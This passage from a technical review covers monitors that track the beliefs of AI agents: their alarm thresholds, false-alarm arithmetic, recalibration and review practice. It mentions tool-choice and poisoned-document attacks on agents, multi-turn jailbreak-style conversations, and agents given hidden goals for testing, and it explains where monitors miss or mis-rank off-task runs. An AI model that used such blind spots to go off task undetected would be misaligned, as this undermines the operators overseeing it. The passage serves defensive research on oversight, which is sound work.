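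The defence did worst against attacks that trick the agent into choosing a plausible but wrong tool, reducing their success rate only from 82% to 64%. Singh and colleagues explain that an attacked run and a harmless one can look identical in this case, so even a complete history may not be enough to tell them apart. They recommend fixed rules about which tools the agent may call.

*DeepContext* tracks a user's intent instead of an agent's. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who work at the company that developed it, wanted to detect users who lead a chatbot towards harmful output over several messages. A neural network updates a list of 2,048 numbers after each message, and a classifier turns this list and the latest message into a risk score. The network learned the update rule from about 437,000 conversations, so there is no separate likelihood to inspect or correct.

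On 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best alternatives. This lead may not come from DeepContext's memory of earlier messages, because the alternatives also had different training data. DeepContext also led by 0.98 to 0.88 on a test with single messages, where memory can't help. Some of the test conversations came from the same collections as its training data, although none were identical.

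### Markov models of what agents do

*PROBGUARD* and *AgentGuard* track states that the monitor can observe. They estimate only the future, so only their transition model can be wrong.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that may leave the kitchen while the stove is on. A designer chooses facts to record, such as whether the stove is on and where the agent is. The monitor counts how often each combination of facts led to another in past runs, and computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. In tests with household agents, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. A stricter setting that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left fewer tasks completed.

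Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on driving software that doesn't use a language model. The table shows how many seconds of warning the monitor gave before a violation in four of the seven scenarios.

| Violation | Alarm below 30% probability of staying safe | Below 50% | Below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
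| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The monitor gave some warning in every scenario, but sometimes only a hundredth of a second, which is too short to be useful. The best threshold also differed from case to case. Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, far fewer than their theory requires for a guarantee. The driving results are therefore an informal test of monitoring with an inaccurate model, but they don't show how the model's error affected the warnings.

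*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a similar monitor that learns its model while the agent is running. For an agent that repairs software bugs, the monitor can estimate the probability of a successful repair and the number of steps still needed. The paper presents a proof of concept and doesn't measure the monitor's accuracy. Because the monitor keeps learning, it could adapt to the wrong evidence until its prediction errors disappear, as Or's search agent did.

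### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a monitor can either send a run to a human reviewer or let it continue. Write $p$ for the probability that the agent is off task, $R$ for the cost of a review and $M$ for the cost of a missed incident. If a review always prevents the incident, sending the run to a reviewer costs $R$, and letting it continue costs $pM$ on average. The monitor should raise an alarm when

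$$p>\frac{R}{M}.$$

If a missed incident costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of an incident exceeds 0.1%. If reviewers prevent only half the incidents, a review is worth half as much, so the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

Shutting an agent down automatically needs a different threshold because it harms honest runs. If $F$ is the harm from stopping an on-task agent, stopping is worthwhile when $pM>(1-p)F$, which means that the odds that the agent is off task exceed $F/M$. If a wrongful stop does a tenth as much harm as an incident, the threshold is a probability of about 9%. A threshold of 99% would make sense only if stopping an honest agent did 99 times as much harm as missing an off-task one.

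An operator can therefore set several thresholds, with mild responses at low beliefs and drastic ones at high beliefs. The household tests support this approach, since warnings prevented many unsafe actions and let the agent complete more tasks than halting did. The harm from an incident also depends on the agent's next action. A belief of 0.05% may be too low to justify interrupting an agent that is reading a file but high enough to justify pausing one that is about to delete a database.

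These thresholds are correct only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a language model supplies the beliefs and is always overconfident, so that the tracker's log-odds are twice as large as they should be. A reported 0.1% corresponds to log-odds of −6.9, and half of that is −3.45, which is a true probability of about 3%. An operator who sets the alarm at a reported 0.1% would therefore ignore runs with a 2% chance of being off task, even though the expected loss from each is 20 times the cost of a review. To catch every run with a true probability above 0.1%, the operator would have to set the alarm at a reported one in a million.

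The error goes the other way if the prior is right but the tracker counts the evidence twice. If one agent in 10,000 is off task, a reported probability of 0.1% means the evidence appears to favour "off task" by 10 to 1. The correct figure is the square root of that, about 3.2 to 1, so the true probability is only 0.03% and the alarm sounds too early. An operator who knows only that a tracker is overconfident therefore can't tell which way to move the threshold.

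### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 90% of bad runs and raises false alarms on 1% of good ones. In a million runs, this gives:

| | Bad runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. If this monitor shut down every run it flagged, it would stop 111 good runs for each bad one.

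Reviewing all the alarms can still be worthwhile. At the costs above, the 10,089 reviews prevent 90 incidents that would have cost as much as 90,000 reviews. But some of the alarms may not be worth reviewing. If one rule in the monitor causes 5,000 of the alarms and finds two of the bad runs, only 0.04% of its alarms are real. That is below the 0.1% threshold, so the operator should drop the rule.

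The same arithmetic applies to Albrethsen and colleagues' test, in which 21% of the conversations were attacks. The reported precision and recall imply about 28 false alarms among the 800 harmless conversations, a rate of 3.5%. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack and the false-alarm and miss rates stayed the same, fewer than 0.25% of alarms would be real, compared with 86% in the test.

A tracker that checks its belief after every action also has many chances to cross a low threshold. With two labels, a fixed goal, a correct model and a prior of one in 10,000, the monitor's belief passes a 0.1% alarm threshold once the evidence reaches 10 to 1. Each unusual action doubles the odds, so four at the start of a run are enough, and the evidence at the moment of the alarm is between 10 and 20 to 1. Between 5% and 10% of on-task agents will therefore set off the alarm if their runs are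 long enough.

In a million runs, that means 50,000 to 100,000 false alarms for 100 bad runs. At the assumed costs, the reviews are still worth about what they cost or more, but few operators could carry out that many. If reviewers have time for only 1,000 runs, the operator has to choose the most suspicious ones, so the tracker's ranking matters more than its calibration. A tracker like the single-number filter would not help with that choice, because it improves the Brier score but not the ranking.

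The operator could also wait for more evidence, since many false alarms would fade after a few ordinary actions. The cost formula leaves this option out because it treats each decision as final. Waiting is reasonable while the agent's next actions are harmless or reversible.

### Recalibration and rechecks

Tests with language models directly support two pieces of advice. The first is to recalibrate beliefs on runs whose true state is known. A simple method fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, to the labelled runs:

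$$\text{corrected log-odds}=a+c\times\text{reported log-odds}.$$

If the tracker doubles all its log-odds, the fitted $c$ will be close to one half. The number $a$ corrects beliefs that are consistently too high or too low. The fitted discount in Al-Lawati and colleagues' experiments makes a similar correction, and its size shows how large the correction can be. Bot-Mod's remaining errors at the 98% level show that the operator also needs to check the corrected beliefs on runs not used in the fitting.

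A hidden state's name can also be misleading. Song and colleagues note that a belief in "high reliability" isn't necessarily the probability of a right answer, and they describe a way to convert the belief into that probability. Suppose 85% of traces in the high state and 30% of those in the low state end in right answers. If the belief in the high state is 90%, the probability of a right answer is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 80%.

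Recalibration can't separate agents that the tracker confuses. Suppose the tracker reports a 99% belief that the agent is off task in each of 1,000 runs, but only 90 are off task and the other 910 are honest agents debugging unfamiliar systems. Recalibration correctly lowers the belief to 9%, but the honest agents still get the same figure as the off-task ones. If the amount of debugging doubles the next month, the correct figure falls to about 5% and the recalibration is out of date. Dixon makes the related point that better calibration can't repair a list of hidden states that leaves out important differences.

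The second piece of advice is to repeat the checks whenever the agent, the monitor's own language model or the kind of task changes. When Al-Lawati and colleagues replaced the language model inside Bot-Mod and refitted its discounts, the false-alarm rate in the original communities rose from 9% to 27% with Llama-3.1 and to 35% with Mistral-7B. The overall score with Mistral-7B was almost unchanged, at 0.738 compared with 0.735, so an operator who looked only at that score would have missed the rise in false alarms.

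How well a defence works also depends on the agent. Singh and colleagues used the same defence to protect four language models from poisoned documents. Attacks succeeded 71% to 78% of the time without the defence, but with it the success rate ranged from 7.5% for Llama-3.3-70B to 31.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Advice carried over from statistics

The rest of the advice comes from statistical reasoning and tests on other kinds of systems. It has not been tested in long-term use with any of the trackers above.

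Labels for off-task runs are scarce. If one run in 10,000 is off-task, a random sample of 10,000 labelled runs contains one such run on average, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Low thresholds are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of a group of runs are off-task, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of them and find none that are.

Developers can get more examples of bad runs by giving agents hidden goals, as Al-Lawati and colleagues did. The tracker's beliefs then need to be corrected for the artificial mix of good and bad runs. Suppose a tracker is calibrated on a test set like DeepContext's, with 210 bad runs and 800 good ones, but the real rate of bad runs is one in 10,000. The correction subtracts about 7.9 nats from the log-odds, which turns a belief of 99% into one of 3.6%. This correction works only if staged bad runs look like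 real ones, and an agent with a goal of its own may behave differently from one that was told to misbehave.

The labels an operator does collect are often a biased sample, because reviewers mostly read runs that set off an alarm. Suppose they review all 10,089 alarms in the example and find the 90 bad runs, then read 1,000 randomly chosen runs from the runs without alarms and find no bad ones. With 95% confidence, they can conclude only that fewer than 0.3% of the runs without alarms are bad, which allows for almost 3,000 missed incidents. The monitor's true detection rate is 90%, but the review results are also consistent with a rate of 3%.

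Reviewers can learn more from reading the same number of runs if they sample heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere, at a known rate in each group. If they read one run in ten from a group, each bad run they find there counts as ten. Some labels will still be missing, because once the monitor stops an agent, nobody can see what it would have done next.

Operators should record the belief after every action, along with the likelihoods behind it, the versions of the agent and monitor, and any response. They can then recompute old beliefs with a corrected model and check whether it would have caught a past incident. Dixon recommends evaluating beliefs separately from the decisions based on them, because how a decision turns out also depends on luck and on how well the belief was used.

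Dixon scores beliefs with both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The logarithmic score is important for rare incidents. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that always reports a zero chance of trouble gets an excellent-looking Brier score of 0.0001, but its logarithmic penalty is infinite the first time an agent goes off task.

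An operator deciding how much to rely on a tracker should consider its past accuracy as well as its stated confidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats an AI system's reported confidence and its validated track record as separate inputs, and reduces the system's influence on decisions when the track record is poor. The tests used simulations and historical market data. A similar policy for an agent monitor would allow automatic shutdowns only for kinds of task where the tracker's past beliefs were accurate. For other tasks, the operator could use a cautious risk estimate and accept more false alarms.

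The alarm about the agent should be separate from the alarm about the monitor's model. The tracker's belief triggers the alarm about the agent, and a betting monitor can trigger the one about the model. If both alarms use the same score, an honest agent on an unfamiliar task looks the same as an off-task agent that the model describes well.

Keeping the agent alarm and the model alarm separate also helps the operator decide what to do. If only the agent alarm sounds, the usual thresholds apply. If both sound, a person should read the log before anything shuts the agent down, unless the agent is about to do something irreversible. If only the model alarm sounds, a low belief in "off task" is no longer reassuring, and reviewers should sample similar runs even though none of them looks suspicious.
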